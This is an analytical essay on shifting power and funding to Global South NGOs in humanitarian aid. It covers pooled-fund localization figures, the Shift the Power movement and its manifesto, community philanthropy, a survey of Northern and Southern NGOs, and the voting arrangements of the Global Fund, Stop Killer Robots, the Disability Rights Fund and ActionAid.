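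The money also went to few organisations. The ten largest local recipients in each country together received 67 per cent of the direct local funding in 2025. Pearson and Rieger suspect that many are larger NGOs in capital cities that can handle the paperwork. The funds for Ethiopia, Somalia and Venezuela gave local organisations more than 70 per cent of their money, while Sudan's gave them 4 per cent, partly because of the country's long suppression of civil society and its civil war.

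In December 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion for humanitarian work through OCHA's funds. The State Department said individual UN agencies would have to "adapt, shrink, or die", as CBS News' *U.S. slashes pledge for U.N. humanitarian aid funding* reported. Devex's *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises* describes power shifting towards Tom Fletcher, the head of OCHA, and the UN coordinators in each country, who would decide how to spend the money. Fletcher had said he wanted 70 per cent of pooled funding to go to local organisations.

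Instead, the local share fell at first. By mid-April 2026, local organisations had received 19 per cent of the year's pooled funding, compared with 55 per cent in 2025, according to Pearson and Rieger. The UN agencies' share had risen from 5 to 52 per cent. One likely reason is that recipients had to spend the American money within six months, and OCHA had vetted few local organisations that could take it. In July, Usher (2026) reported in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share of humanitarian pooled funds* that aid workers in the Global South were stunned, and that the UN was promising to raise the local share in the next round.

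The smaller share may not mean less money, because the pooled funds are much larger. If they give out about $2.7 billion in 2026, 19 per cent of it will match what local organisations got in 2025. The April figure was also provisional. But a rise to 70 per cent would have been hard to arrange so quickly. Twelve of the funds that were due American money gave local organisations $245 million directly in 2025. Seventy per cent of the $1.5 billion that the United States allotted to these twelve would be about $1.07 billion, more than four times as much.

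allAfrica's *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?* reports that the United States has added $1.8 billion for the next round and given aid groups 12 months to spend it. If the local share stays low, lack of time will be a weaker explanation. Some local leaders want international NGOs to leave the pooled funds. Development Today's *Local NGO leaders call on international relief agencies to stop competing* (2026) reports that De-Joseph Kakisingi, a gynaecologist who heads the national NGO forum in the Democratic Republic of Congo, has argued for this for two years.

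### Why donors still use intermediaries

Donors' most practical reason for using intermediaries is a shortage of staff. A ministry with three people working on South Sudan can manage one grant of $20 million to UNICEF, but not a hundred grants of $200,000 each. Pearson and Rieger add that some local NGOs want an intermediary because it shares their risks and gives technical help.

Pooled funds are one answer to the staffing problem, since OCHA can vet an organisation once for every donor. But OCHA has limited staff too, which may be why so few organisations receive most of the money. A local organisation could also run the fund itself. Pearson and Rieger cite a 2025 mapping that lists 69 NGO-led funds and similar mechanisms, 19 of them locally led, but few publish enough data to show how well they work.

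Donors also worry about losing money to fraud, and the briefcase NGOs of Kampala show that they are right to check. A large agency can usually repay a missing $100,000 and survive, but a small NGO might have to close. These risks are a good reason to have someone check the accounts, but they don't show that the checker has to be foreign, or that local organisations lose more to fraud than international ones do. Finding out whether local organisations lose more would require comparing losses in both under equally strict audits.

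Intermediaries can also shift risk onto local organisations. In Somalia, local organisations receive a large share of pooled funding partly because international staff cannot safely reach many places. Barter and Sumlut, cited by Pearson and Rieger, call this "low quality localisation" because local organisations end up in the most dangerous areas out of necessity, not because anyone wanted them to lead.

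Supporters of localization reply that intermediaries are expensive. If a UN agency and an international NGO each keep 7 per cent of a $1 million grant for overheads, about $865,000 is left before either has paid the staff who manage the project. World Bank evaluators heard anecdotal reports of UN overheads as high as 40 per cent in some contracts. Refugees International's *Passing the Buck*, on the economics of localizing aid in Ukraine, recommends that donors require full overheads for Ukrainian partners and consider moving the country's pooled fund to a Ukrainian host. Refugees International campaigns for such reforms, so an independent comparison would be useful.

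A fair comparison would also include the work that intermediaries do. If a donor drops UNICEF and hires five people to vet and audit local partners, their salaries are a cost of direct funding. Paying local organisations' full overheads would also use up some of the savings. An earlier study of pooled funds found that larger grants had lower overheads per dollar, but a large grant can go to a Somali NGO as easily as to a British one. I think direct funding probably saves money where a capable local organisation already exists, but the amount must depend on how much checking the donor still has to do.

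### What the pledge changed

Oxfam America credits the Grand Bargain with helping to make localization a widely accepted norm and with creating "a degree of accountability". The partner lists that UN agencies publish support this, because they now let outsiders see how little WFP passes on. Critics can also hold a donor to a percentage more easily than to a promise to respect local leadership.

It is harder to show that the pledge moved money. The share going directly to local organisations rose from 1.8 per cent in 2019 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, but much of this money came from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have not signed the Grand Bargain. From 2022 to 2024, the governments that have signed it together gave local organisations about $0.5 billion directly, while Saudi Arabia gave $1.9 billion. The signatories might have given even less without the pledge, but there is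 no comparison group to test this.

The signatories faced few consequences for missing the target. No body could fine them or make them explain themselves. Until 2023 they could also dispute the method of counting, and each had a reason to choose one that made its own results look better. Caritas Europa's *Advancing local leadership in humanitarian action* scored donors, UN agencies and international NGOs on their commitments more broadly, and the highest score was 77 out of 100.

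NEAR, a network of Southern organisations, says in *Under pressure* (2025) that a model steered mostly by international actors from the global level is ineffective and "no longer legitimate". According to ICVA's *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report*, NEAR's policy director also raised the concern that pooled funds are making OCHA a new gatekeeper. Critics such as the NGO network Forus add that giving local organisations money is not enough if others still make the decisions.

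A campaign coalition that promised a quarter of its budget to Southern members would face some of the same problems. It would have to say whether the Nairobi office of a British charity counts as a Southern member, and whether a grant for conference travel counts as much as a salary. But its promise would be much easier to check than the Grand Bargain, because a coalition has one budget and its secretariat could publish every payment on a single page.

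## Shift the Power: the attempt to move decisions as well as money

A coalition could spend a quarter of its budget on Southern members and still let its secretariat decide what they all campaign for. Shift the Power, a second aid reform movement that began in the same year as the Grand Bargain, tries to address this problem by moving decisions and control of resources, as well as funds, to communities and Southern organisations.

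### A conference hashtag and a manifesto

The movement's name began as a hashtag for a conference in Johannesburg that the Global Fund for Community Foundations (GFCF) was planning in 2016. The GFCF makes small grants to locally run funds around the world. In *The birth of #ShiftThePower*, its director, Hodgson (2021), recalls that people who receive aid had few incentives to criticise funders, and that she wanted the event to put power on the agenda from the start.

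The conference took place on 1 and 2 December. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported more than 300 participants from 50 countries, and Hodgson's later accounts give between 350 and 400. She says most came from the Global South. International NGOs made up only 1 per cent of participants, according to the Global Fund for Community Foundations' *#ShiftThePower* (2018). Staff of such NGOs often told Hodgson "We're already doing that" when she raised the subject with them.

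Accounts of who started the movement differ. Banks and colleagues credit a coalition of Southern NGOs that the GFCF coordinated, while Hodgson describes her own organisation choosing a slogan. Northern funders also helped from the beginning. The Mott Foundation's *Global Community Philanthropy Summit* records the American foundation's $25,000 grant towards the event, and USAID registered to attend. So even if Northern organisations later took the movement over, it was not wholly Southern to begin with.

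The movement had no common text until November 2019, when a small group from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the United Kingdom drafted a manifesto in London (Emerhi, 2022, *#ShiftThePower Manifesto for Change*). Its nine points, listed in the Global Fund for Community Foundations' *#ShiftthePower*, call for an end to "international development" as a framework, on the grounds that it divides communities in the North from those in the South. They also call for a system that no longer revolves around transferring funds and finding quick solutions. Outside money should build on what a community already has, and an organisation's capacity should mean its roots and following in a community rather than its ability to meet a funder's requirements. Other points call for dropping words such as "beneficiaries", challenging the dominance of English and having people in the sector question their own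 power.

The manifesto sets no percentage target or deadline. It therefore avoids the accounting disputes over the Grand Bargain's 25 per cent target, because nobody can satisfy it by reclassifying a grant. But a Northern NGO could endorse all nine points without giving up control over any decision, and no one could prove that it had broken its word.

### How community philanthropy is meant to work

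The movement's main practical proposal is community philanthropy, in which people pool their own money, skills and contacts to pay for what their community needs. Hodgson (2020), in *Disrupting and democratising development*, traces it to old customs of mutual help, such as *harambee* in Kenya and the savings clubs called *stokvels* in South Africa, and to the American community foundation. Frederick Goff, a banker and lawyer, set up the first community foundation, in Cleveland, in 1914 because he was troubled by bequests tied to problems that no longer existed. His foundation held money permanently for the city and could spend the income on new needs.

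Hodgson and Pond, in *How Community Philanthropy Shifts Power*, a guide for donors, set out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every community has some assets, and pooling them gives it more power.
2. People who contribute become co-investors, so they care more about the results.
3. A community that brings its own resources can deal with an outside donor on more equal terms.
4. An organisation with local contributors has to answer to them as well as to its foreign funder.

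Tewa, a women's fund in Nepal, aims to raise half its money there. It also invites the women's groups that receive its grants to give something back, so a group can be both donor and recipient. In Latvia, most donors to the Valmiera Region Community Foundation are residents who give between €20 and €100.

Most of these funds also take foreign money. A fund that divides one big grant into small ones of $200 to $1,500 is an intermediary, though Hodgson and Pond argue that it differs from the usual kind because it chooses to make grants and answers to local contributors.

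The third step is the weakest. If villagers raise $300 towards a $10,000 project, the foreign donor can still withdraw the other $9,700. Hodgson and Pond reply that the size of a local contribution matters less than the trust it creates. The Dutch study by Kinsbergen and colleagues, which found no clear link between funding shares and equality, gives this some support. But the direct evidence comes largely from the GFCF's own grantees, and Hodgson runs the GFCF. Hodgson and Pond also report that new grantees of the Inter-American Foundation, a US government body, had contributed $1.33 for every dollar it invested. The foundation asks grantees to commit matching resources, so the figure shows that poor communities can find such resources, but it is little evidence of whether they gained a say in return.

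Local donors can also be domineering. Hodgson acknowledges that small elites hold most of the financial capital in the Global South, that collective traditions can reinforce men's authority, and that critics accuse American community foundations of putting wealthy donors' priorities first. A fund that relies on a local landowner may hesitate to support his tenants, and a foreign grant might then make the fund more independent. This suggests that an organisation gains most from having several kinds of funder and not depending too heavily on any of them.

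### Localization, locally led development and decolonisation

People in the sector often use "Shift the Power" as another name for three other reforms. The policy brief *Where do we go from here?* (Banks, Bukenya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the four terms. The table illustrates these distinctions with an invented Ghanaian health charity and its British partner.

| Term | What its supporters want moved | What might change for the Ghanaian charity |
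| --- | --- | --- |
| Localization | Humanitarian funding and leadership | It receives the cholera grant that the British NGO used to get |
| Locally led development | Control over development plans, with Northern support | It decides that the next project will be about clean water, and the British NGO helps to pay |
| Shift the Power | Decisions and resources, so that Northern NGOs are no longer central | It raises part of its budget in Ghana and calls on the British NGO only when it wants to |
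| Decolonisation | The authority to say whose knowledge and standards count | British staff lose their automatic right to judge whether its work is good |

In practice, nearly half the Northern NGOs in the study by Banks and colleagues, and over 30 per cent of the Southern ones, used these terms interchangeably. Northern NGOs that chose one term mostly chose "localization", while Southern NGOs most often chose "locally led development". CHS Doha's *Localisation is not Decolonisation* objects that localization does not transfer full decision-making authority to the organisations that receive the money. The choice of word can therefore lower expectations. If a donor promises localization and gives the charity in Ghana its cholera grant, the charity may have no grounds to complain that the donor still picked the district.

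Mathews (2022), in *Localization, decolonizing and #ShiftThePower; are we saying the same thing?*, asks whether the conversation is a passing fad. He heads Peace Direct, which had supported local peacebuilders for almost two decades when a caller asked in 2016 if it was interested in localization. In a comment on his post, Alan Fowler wondered whether the sector was merely updating the decentralisation plans that international NGOs had adopted in the 1990s.

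### What NGOs say they have changed

Banks and colleagues tried to find out what NGOs had done beyond talking. In November and December 2022 they circulated an online survey in English, French and Spanish, mainly through the mailing lists of NGO networks. More than 830 people began it. They analysed responses from the 458 who completed the questions about power imbalances, 211 from Southern NGOs and 247 from Northern ones. Only 267 people reached the final section.

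This is a convenience sample of people who happened to receive the invitation and chose to reply, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. At least 115 of the Southern respondents were in Ghana or Uganda, and at least 142 of the Northern ones in the Netherlands or the United Kingdom, where the main networks that sent out the survey are based. People who answer a long survey about power are probably more interested in sharing power than their colleagues are. One of the networks, Partos, also supported the research through its Shift the Power Lab. The answers are organisations' descriptions of themselves, which their partners might dispute.

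About 77 per cent of Northern and 71 per cent of Southern respondents considered relations between Northern and Southern NGOs in general clearly unequal. Both groups, especially the Northern NGOs, saw their own partnerships as less unequal. They may be right if the survey attracted unusually good partners, but people also notice inequality more easily in other people's relationships.

The clearest pattern is that more Northern NGOs reported sharing decisions with Southern partners on programmes than on policy. A programme is a project with an end date, while policy means the principles that apply to all of an organisation's work, such as how it chooses partners and what reports it expects. On programmes, 44 per cent said they had created them jointly with partners, and 12.5 per cent said partners led them. On policy, 27 per cent said they had consulted partners, 15 per cent said they had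 moved towards equal decisions, and 4 per cent said they let partners lead.

These percentages are based on few organisations. The policy brief lists 80 Northern NGOs for programmes and 75 for policy, so the 44 per cent is about 35 organisations and the 4 per cent is three. Southern respondents were less likely to report partner-led programmes, at 4.1 per cent, or two organisations out of 49. The gap between programmes and policy is still large enough to take seriously, and it fits Elbers and Schulpen's finding that Northern NGOs write the rules. A Ugandan partner might now help choose the districts for a training project while the Northern NGO alone decides that projects last three years and may not include lobbying. A campaign coalition would have the same division if Southern members planned the regional events and the secretariat wrote the strategy.

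Banks and colleagues are uneasy about who began these conversations. Nearly 70 per cent of Northern respondents said they had started the discussions with their partners. Among Southern respondents, a third said they had started them and almost 45 per cent called it a mutual initiative, so at most about 22 per cent could have credited the Northern side. That is far fewer than we would expect from the Northern answers. The two groups were not necessarily each other's partners, so both sets of answers may be accurate. But Northern NGOs may have overstated their part, in which case the process was less Northern-led than it appears.

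Other answers support the researchers' concern better. About 80 per cent of Northern NGOs had discussed the imbalance internally, compared with just under 60 per cent of Southern ones. Around a tenth of Northern NGOs had taken no action, compared with a third of Southern NGOs. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because organisations that make few of the decisions have less power to hand over.

Asked what should change next, Southern survey respondents most often named better and more direct access to funds, without a Northern NGO in between. Some 36 per cent gave this answer, the highest share for any priority in either group. Northern respondents most often wanted to involve Southern NGOs more deeply in decisions and programmes. Nearly a third of them mentioned this, compared with a quarter of Southern respondents. Another 28 per cent of Northern NGOs wanted to improve the terms of their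 own grants.

The Southern NGOs in this sample asked first for money, which fits poorly with the manifesto's call to look beyond money as the central driver of change. A Southern NGO can want both local roots and a direct grant from Berlin, but a movement that speaks for Southern organisations still has to take this answer into account. The NGOs may see money as the quickest way to gain a say in decisions.

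### Three measures of a real shift

Banks and colleagues then used three theories to judge how far each of the 14 actions mentioned by at least a tenth of organisations would shift power. They drew on the political scientist Robert Dahl to ask whether an action moves decision-making power, and on Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence to ask whether it makes the Southern NGO less subject to outside control. They used the work of the sociologist W. Richard Scott to ask whether the action would last, which depends on formal rules, shared expectations and beliefs that people take for granted.

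The table gives their judgements on eight of the 14 actions in shortened form.

| Action | Moves decisions? | Reduces dependence? | What it needs in order to last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting partners on policy | No, they do not control the outcome | No | Commitments that partners can enforce |
| Moving towards equal decisions on policy | Partly, if partners can enforce it | No | A binding mechanism for shared decisions |
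| Involving partners in programme design | Partly, without the final say | Indirectly | Authority over the final decision |
| Letting partners lead programmes | Largely, if they have financial autonomy | Indirectly | Legal and financial guarantees |
| Creating advisory or decision-making bodies | Depends on their powers | No | Powers beyond giving advice |
| Appointing more diverse managers | No | No | Real influence over agenda and strategy |
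| Helping partners to raise funds | No | Perhaps in the long term | Long-term, unrestricted money |
| Giving more flexible funding | Partly, over how to spend it | Partly | Reform of the funding system |

Most of the other six actions are milder, such as holding conversations about power or avoiding certain phrases. Nine of the 14 do nothing to reduce dependence, and none of the other five removes it. Banks and colleagues believe all 14 could become permanent, but each would need a further step.

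The scores are the researchers' judgements about kinds of action, not measurements of what happened in each organisation. A joint committee with a binding vote would deserve a better score than one that meets once a year to hear the director's plans. The third measure barely distinguishes between the actions, because any of them could last under the right conditions. The second measure is more informative. Helping partners to raise funds was the most common action on funding, reported by 38 per cent of the Northern and 35 per cent of the Southern NGOs that answered the question, but it does not change the Northern NGO's own budget. One Northern respondent hoped such training would make partners less dependent but admitted, "In practice this remains very difficult."

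Considering the measures separately also shows what a reform can achieve on its own. A Southern NGO with a vote on policy but only one funder may be afraid to use the vote. One with enough money of its own can leave the partnership, but can't change its partner's policy unless it has some right to do so.

### Have Northern organisations taken over the movement?

In a blog post, Banks and Henry argue that Northern NGOs now dominate a debate meant to give Southern organisations more power. The policy brief asks whether the sector is "colonising the decolonisation agenda". Northern bodies have adopted the "Shift the Power" name. Partos published a paper on the subject (Greijn, Chanase and colleagues 2022, *Dream paper*), and the Dutch foreign ministry has embraced the hashtag.

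The objection is serious because if Northern NGOs decide what shifting power means, they will probably choose reforms they find acceptable, such as training and new vocabulary, and leave out those that would make them smaller. Among the Northern NGOs that named their main barrier, about 9 per cent cited fear of what success would mean for their own survival. Some international NGOs also register their country offices as local organisations and raise money there. Hodgson warns that this can crowd out local groups, which lack a global communications department.

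Banks and colleagues go further and say that Northern NGOs do not ask whether they should stop being intermediaries altogether. They interpret this as Lukes's third dimension of power, which leads people to accept an arrangement as natural. That seems too strong, since 30 per cent of the Northern respondents also named direct funding for Southern NGOs as a priority. These NGOs can at least imagine donors bypassing them, though the survey cannot show whether they would welcome it when their own grants came up for renewal.

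The survey offers only modest support for the charge of takeover. Five of the 47 Southern NGOs that answered the question (nearly 11 per cent) named it as their main barrier, while 55 per cent named Northern dominance of funding, agendas and compliance. Southern activists also helped to write the Partos paper, including Charles Kojo Vandyck, one of the manifesto's original authors. Hodgson finds the hashtag's spread satisfying and calls it "a brand that nobody can own". Banks and Henry founded One World Together, a platform that collects small monthly donations for partner organisations, at first from the British public. Banks and her co-authors list it among the promising alternatives. It may well be one, but it too began with people in Britain designing a better system.

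Defenders of the Northern NGOs can reply that incremental change is still progress. Northern NGOs hold most of the power, so some of them have to take part in giving it up, and a partner that helps design programmes is better off than one that receives finished plans. In the full research report on the survey, Banks and colleagues partly agree. They say that their criticism does not diminish the importance of Northern efforts, but add that a Northern NGO can take back what it gives.

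The value of a small reform depends largely on whether it makes a larger one easier. Graham Leicester, whose framework Banks and colleagues use, distinguishes innovations that prolong an existing system from those that disrupt it and those that replace it. Suppose a Dutch NGO creates a Southern advisory board. If the board publishes its advice and the director has to explain each refusal, members gain evidence to support a demand for a vote. If the board meets in private and the NGO cites it in grant applications, it may protect the old arrangement by making it look reformed. Both boards would appear in the survey as the same action, so the survey cannot show how much of the reported change makes larger reforms easier.

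### Fragile NGOs and the aid cuts

Some of the sharpest criticism from the South is of Southern NGOs. Barbara Nost directs the Zambian Governance Foundation, which began as an intermediary for donor money and now promotes community philanthropy. She told Emerhi that foreign funding had often created "bloated NGOs in the Global South" that were extremely vulnerable to external shocks and detached from their original mandate. She said local NGOs should stop treating donors as saviours and make more use of what they already have.

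Others blame the terms of foreign funding more than the money itself. Banks and colleagues cite a report by Humentum, a network for NGO finance and management, which calls the shortage of money for overheads a "starvation cycle". An NGO can be bloated and still short of money, with forty project staff and no reserves to pay any of them after the grant ends. Better terms would help NGOs build reserves but would do less about the detachment that worries Nost, because donors also influence what kind of organisation survives. In Cambodia, according to research that Banks and colleagues cite, donors were more willing to treat NGOs as legitimate if they had adopted managerial practices than if they stressed their local roots. The Treatment Action Campaign avoided detachment despite its foreign grants, but it had a large membership to answer to.

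The aid cuts since 2025 have strengthened Nost's warning. An NGO with one large foreign funder could lose most of its income because of an election in another country, however good its work was. Banks and colleagues, who did their survey before the cuts, conclude that the cuts now threaten even the partial progress they found, and that NGOs need new ways to raise money. Interest in local resources was already growing before the cuts. In August 2024, the Uganda National NGO Forum's *#ShiftThePower* reported on a meeting with the GFCF about the future of aid.

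Local giving cannot fill the gap quickly, however. Residents of Valmiera give €20 to €100 each, so an NGO that lost a €200,000 grant would need 2,000 to 10,000 such donors, and most people in Zambia or Uganda have much less to spare than Latvians. The cuts have also removed a backer of community philanthropy. Before USAID closed, it had a programme called Localworks that encouraged local communities to draw on their own expertise and resources, as Hodgson and Pond describe.

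Donor governments may also use the movement's language to justify spending less. A minister who wants to close a health programme can say that communities should rely on their own assets. The manifesto doesn't support this argument, since it assumes that outside funding will continue and calls for it to build on local resources. Spending cuts also wouldn't meet the request of the Southern NGOs that put direct funding first in 2022, which was for donors to pay them without an intermediary.

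## Seats, votes and budgets: decision roles in past campaigns

A direct grant from a donor would free a Southern NGO from some of its Northern partner's rules, but would not give it a vote on what the two do together. The Shift the Power manifesto asks for control over decisions but doesn't specify who should vote on which. Organisations whose Northern and Southern members share a board, a committee or an assembly have had to decide this in their rules. Some of them fund or run aid programmes rather than campaigns, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

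### What partners decide, and how

A campaign coalition makes five main kinds of decision. The table illustrates each with the invented pesticide campaign, in which Southern members wanted a slower ban.

| Decision | What it covers | What a Southern member might ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The demands and their wording | A three-year transition for small farmers |
| Strategy | Which governments to lobby, when, and what to concede | Early meetings with African agriculture ministers |
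| Money | The budget, salaries and grants to members | A paid organiser in Malawi |
| Membership | Who may join and who sits on the committee | A seat for a farmers' union |
| Public voice | Who speaks to journalists and officials | A Kenyan toxicologist as spokesperson |

Whoever chooses the committee's members decides who will vote on the text and the budget next year. This power is easy to overlook because membership decisions come up rarely and seem administrative.

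A member can take part in any of these decisions in four ways. It can propose a draft or motion to the others, vote and perhaps lose, block a decision alone or with a few allies, or leave and withdraw its name and work.

A partner that can block a decision always has a decision role. A partner with a vote has one only if that vote could change the result, and a partner that can leave has one only if the others need it to stay. The right to make proposals is not enough on its own, because the other partners can ignore them.

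### Four Southern seats out of twelve

Suppose a steering committee has eight seats for Northern members and four for Southern ones, and everyone attends. The voting rule then matters as much as the number of seats.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Southern votes needed to block the eight Northern members | Northern votes the four Southern members need for their own proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
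| Simple majority | 7 | They cannot block | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | They cannot block | 4 |
| Three quarters | 9 | All 4 | 5 |
| A majority in each group | 5 Northern and 3 Southern | 2 | 5 |

Under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, the eight Northern members can pass anything they agree on, even if all four Southern members oppose it. Under a three-quarters rule, they need one more vote, so the Southern members can block a proposal only if none of them sides with the North. If a proposal needs a majority in each group, two Southern members can block it, because the other two are only half of their group.

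The last column shows the drawback of this protection: the harder it is to pass a motion, the more Northern votes the Southern members need to pass their own. If the committee has not yet adopted a text, four Southern members who can block may get their transition period by refusing to approve anything without it. If the committee has already adopted an immediate ban, the same rule protects the ban, and they need five Northern votes to amend it. The power to block is most useful to members who are present when the committee writes its first text.

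### Blocking: the board of the Global Fund

The Global Fund, a foundation in Geneva that pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, uses a rule of this kind. Its bylaws, as amended in May 2022, give the board twenty voting members in two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). One group has eight seats for donors, one for private companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven seats for developing countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and one, called "Communities", for an NGO representative who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

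The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. With all ten present, that means seven votes, so four members of either group can block a motion, however many donors support it. The three civil-society members therefore need one government on their side to block, and the two of them who speak for Southern NGOs and for patients need two more votes. If two government representatives miss the meeting, only eight members of the group are present and six must agree, so the three civil-society votes are enough to block.

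Holders of these seats have a say over the strategy, the budget and funding proposals, all of which the board approves. The Global Fund also requires two-thirds of each group to confirm a new executive director. The positions of chair and vice-chair alternate between the groups every three years.

The bylaws also show the difference between blocking and proposing. The board can approve a motion without a vote unless four members of one group object. But if the motion is to refuse funding, it passes unless four members of *each* group object. Under this procedure, the developing countries and NGOs can therefore block a grant, but they cannot save one from refusal without help from at least four members of the donor group. The Secretariat coordinates the papers the board discusses, so its staff have much of the power to propose.

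The Communities delegation at first took part in every discussion but had no vote. Rivers reported in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, written for the watchdog Aidspan, that the board then gave the delegation a vote. In Arnstein's terms, the delegation moved from consultation to something close to partnership.

It is much harder to establish what the vote changed. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* claims that the civil-society delegations can influence decisions that significantly affect policy and programmes. The rules make this plausible, but the delegation has an interest in saying so. Better evidence would be minutes showing that a motion donors wanted failed because the NGO and Communities delegations opposed it. Even a list of such motions would leave out those that donors dropped in advance because they expected to lose.

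The Global Fund is also a limited comparison for a campaign because it needs governments and NGOs in poor countries to carry out its programmes. A board that ignored them would have trouble spending its money well. Few campaigns depend on their Southern members as much.

### Voting as a minority: Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots, which formed in 2012 after leading NGOs had taken up autonomous weapons, is closer to the example of the twelve seats. Under the campaign's *Terms of Reference* (2018), its steering committee approved the strategy, the budget and every document issued in the campaign's name. The committee also decided which NGOs could join the campaign and appointed its own members. It made decisions by consensus where possible and otherwise by a simple majority of those present.

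When the committee decided by email, silence counted as agreement. This rule favoured organisations whose staff had time to read every draft. A colleague in Bogotá who was travelling for a week could consent to a policy paper without opening it.

The document listed eleven member organisations, only one of which was Southern, a Latin American and Caribbean network called SEHLAC. The committee wrote that it wanted more NGOs from the Global South, particularly from Africa and the Middle East. Five years later, when Stop Killer Robots (2023) advertised up to three new seats, the committee had shrunk to nine organisations and SEHLAC was still the only Southern one.

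The advertisement had some effect. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a new committee of nine that includes CYMEF, a Nigerian youth organisation, and Protection, an NGO based in both Egypt and France. Three of the nine members were Southern, if we count Protection as Southern. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now lists twelve members, after the addition of Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. None of these three is Southern, so the Southern share has fallen from a third to a quarter.

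If the campaign still uses a simple majority, the nine other organisations can outvote the three Southern members whenever the nine agree. Even a three-quarters rule would not help the Southern members, since nine is exactly three quarters of twelve. The campaign shares its current terms of reference only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check which rule applies. In a committee that usually reaches consensus, three determined members may still achieve a lot by arguing.

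Public documents do not show that the new seats changed the campaign's demands. In 2018 the campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. By the time it advertised the new seats in 2023, it was calling more broadly for new international law on autonomy in weapons. SEHLAC was the only Southern organisation on the committee when this change happened, and may have argued for or against it. New members had to endorse the goal of a legally binding instrument before they could join. This is a reasonable condition for a campaign, but it means that they could not question its main aim from their seats.

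A later change fits the timing better because it came after the Nigerian and Egyptian-French members had joined. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* describes a decision to widen the campaign's work to AI systems that help armed forces choose targets, and to the collection of personal data that feeds such systems. The report does not state who proposed the change. The campaign also supported the first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons in Africa, although an all-Northern committee could have done so too. The meeting, held in Freetown in April 2024, ended with West African states calling for a binding treaty.

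Control of the money is changing as well. In 2018 Mines Action Canada, a committee member, held the campaign's funds, and every payment needed signatures from both it and the campaign's coordinator. The campaign has since become a Swiss association, and its finances and staffing are moving to an independent secretariat in Geneva. This takes control of the accounts from a Northern member without giving it to a Southern one. The executive director works in Geneva, and the other staff whose locations appear on the website are in London and Ontario.

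Southern members receive some of the money as small grants, but the grants give them no say over the campaign's budget. Between June 2024 and March 2025, the campaign gave members $232,280 in these grants for work in 26 countries, including Ghana, Pakistan and Paraguay.

### Half the votes on grants: the Disability Rights Fund

The Disability Rights Fund, a grant-maker for organisations of disabled people, practises participatory grantmaking, in which people from the groups that a fund supports help to decide who receives its grants. According to the profile by Candid (2018), the grantmaking committee consists of four activists with disabilities and four representatives of the institutions that finance the fund. The Heller School's *Disability Rights Fund* reports that the fund gave $4.5 million to 136 organisations in 2021.

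If the committee needs a majority of all eight members, neither the four activists nor the four donors can approve a grant alone. The activists can therefore block a grant that only the donors support, which members of a purely advisory panel cannot do. The activists still need at least one donor's vote to approve a grant they want.

The fund's staff screen applications before the committee considers them, and the recommendations include a summary of each organisation and its project. Some screening is unavoidable because eight people who meet occasionally cannot read every application in full. But an activist on the committee may never hear about a promising group that the staff judged ineligible. If the fund published its eligibility rules and a list of rejected applicants, the activists could check this part of the process.

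The fund has paid more attention to evidence than most organisations that share decisions, but its studies are less independent than they might seem. *Reflecting a Movement's Principles in Grantmaking Structure* (Levine and Kawano-Chiu, 2021) presents evidence for the benefits of participation. Kawano-Chiu was the fund's own evaluation manager, and Levine headed BLE Solutions, the firm that had evaluated the fund a year earlier. The Ford Foundation paid for the study through a $72,000 grant to the fund itself (Ford Foundation, *Disability Rights Fund Inc*, 2019). Insiders understand how a committee works better than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to judge it favourably.

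The evaluation by BLE Solutions drew on 85 people in five countries. The Disability Rights Fund quotes the evaluation's finding that disability movements are less inclusive in countries where the fund is not present. Even if that is right, the fund's committee, which includes activists, may not be the cause, because the fund also brings money and advice. A conventional donor that spent the same sum might have had the same effect. The fund may also have chosen countries where activists were already open to working with marginalised groups.

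An outside company, Universalia, whose team included people with disabilities, conducted a later evaluation with support from the American and Australian governments, which both finance the fund (Disability Rights Fund, 2024). One aim was to identify what the fund as a whole had contributed to a sample of advocacy successes, which would not show whether four activists chose better grants than four donors would have chosen alone. The fund could learn more by asking its donor representatives to rank the applications privately before each meeting, then comparing their rankings with the committee's decisions. If the two nearly always matched, the activists' votes would be changing little.

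### Giving up ownership: ActionAid

ActionAid's ownership changed when it went from being a British charity with programmes abroad to a federation that its national members govern together. In January 2004 it moved its headquarters from London to Johannesburg, which an article in D+C attributes to ActionAid's core values and ways of working.

The change in how ActionAid was governed mattered more than its better-publicised move to Johannesburg, because a secretariat there can still answer to a board in London. *Decentralizing can make global human rights groups stronger*, an insider's account published by OpenGlobalRights, describes how ActionAid replaced a mainly appointed international board with a General Assembly that its members elect. ActionAid UK gave up ownership of the organisation and lost power, though the account adds that it no longer has to carry all the risks alone.

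The members used their new authority to challenge Ramesh Singh, the chief executive who oversaw the reforms. *ActionAid International*, a teaching case from Harvard, describes him preparing to step down after seven years and fearing that the newly empowered country units would take the organisation in the wrong direction. Their resistance to someone who had helped to empower them is better evidence of a real shift than any statement of values, but it does not show that they were right or that they won.

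More recent documents show the Assembly making specific decisions. ActionAid reports that in June 2019 the Assembly approved the first countries to try new models for their national organisations. It also set expectations for choosing the next secretary general, although the international board ran the recruitment.

Fundraising has changed less. Future of Good's *There are 30 locally-run ActionAids all over the world* reports that ActionAid still struggles with the gap between what its Northern and Southern members raise. Richer members could therefore use their donations as leverage without winning a vote. One remedy is to let all members decide how to share the money. ActionAid planned to put before its General Assembly a new system meant to allocate resources more fairly and transparently.

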